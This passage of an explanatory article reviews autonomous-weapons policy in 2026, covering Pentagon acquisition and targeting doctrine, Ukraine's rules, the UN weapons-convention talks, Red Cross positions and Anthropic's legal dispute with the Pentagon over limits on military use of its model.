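Another Pentagon initiative, Project Agincourt, aims to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems in general. Its leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems grow and which the department cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a good way to find drones that often miss, but it can easily overlook drones that attack the wrong target, because such attacks are rare and often leave no record.

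The military's plans for human control are changing too. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It says the speed of war and progress by adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. When journalists asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict the doctrine's account of the future.

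### Ukraine's policy and the UN conference

Ukraine officially bans AI in the final stage of an attack. Taken literally, this would rule out the terminal guidance systems it buys in large numbers. The policy presumably means that a person must decide to attack, after which software may steer. It is unclear whether authorising attacks within an area would satisfy the policy. The head of Swarmer has described drones that would find and strike any tank in a given zone, and the "Terminator mode" test apparently went further.

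Diplomats have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), countries agreed that a group of government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

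About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

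The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) was less satisfied and said it regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026) argued in *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

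A higher hit rate would not resolve the Red Cross's concern about unpredictability, because a commander who authorises a weapon to operate in an area can't tell from a good average what it will do there. But a ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test for "unpredictable", since every weapon sometimes surprises its users. The test could require an assurance case that states the conditions in which the weapon works and shows that its users can recognise when those conditions no longer hold. Supporters of faster fielding could reply that an enemy who ignores the rules would gain an advantage while others gathered evidence. The Red Cross holds that the growing risks make binding rules more urgent.

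### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American AI company Anthropic has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over who may decide how the military uses a commercial model. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

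A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

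*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June memorandum also bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. A military can't depend on a weapon that its supplier could switch off in the middle of a battle. But the supplier may be the first to find a dangerous fault. If it isn't allowed to disable the model, the military needs a fast way to receive the supplier's warning and withdraw the model.

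The dispute has little direct bearing on today's attack drones, most of which run small vision networks rather than large language models like Claude. A supplier's contract also only restricts what the buyer may do, while a timer or area check built into the weapon still works if the buyer makes a mistake.
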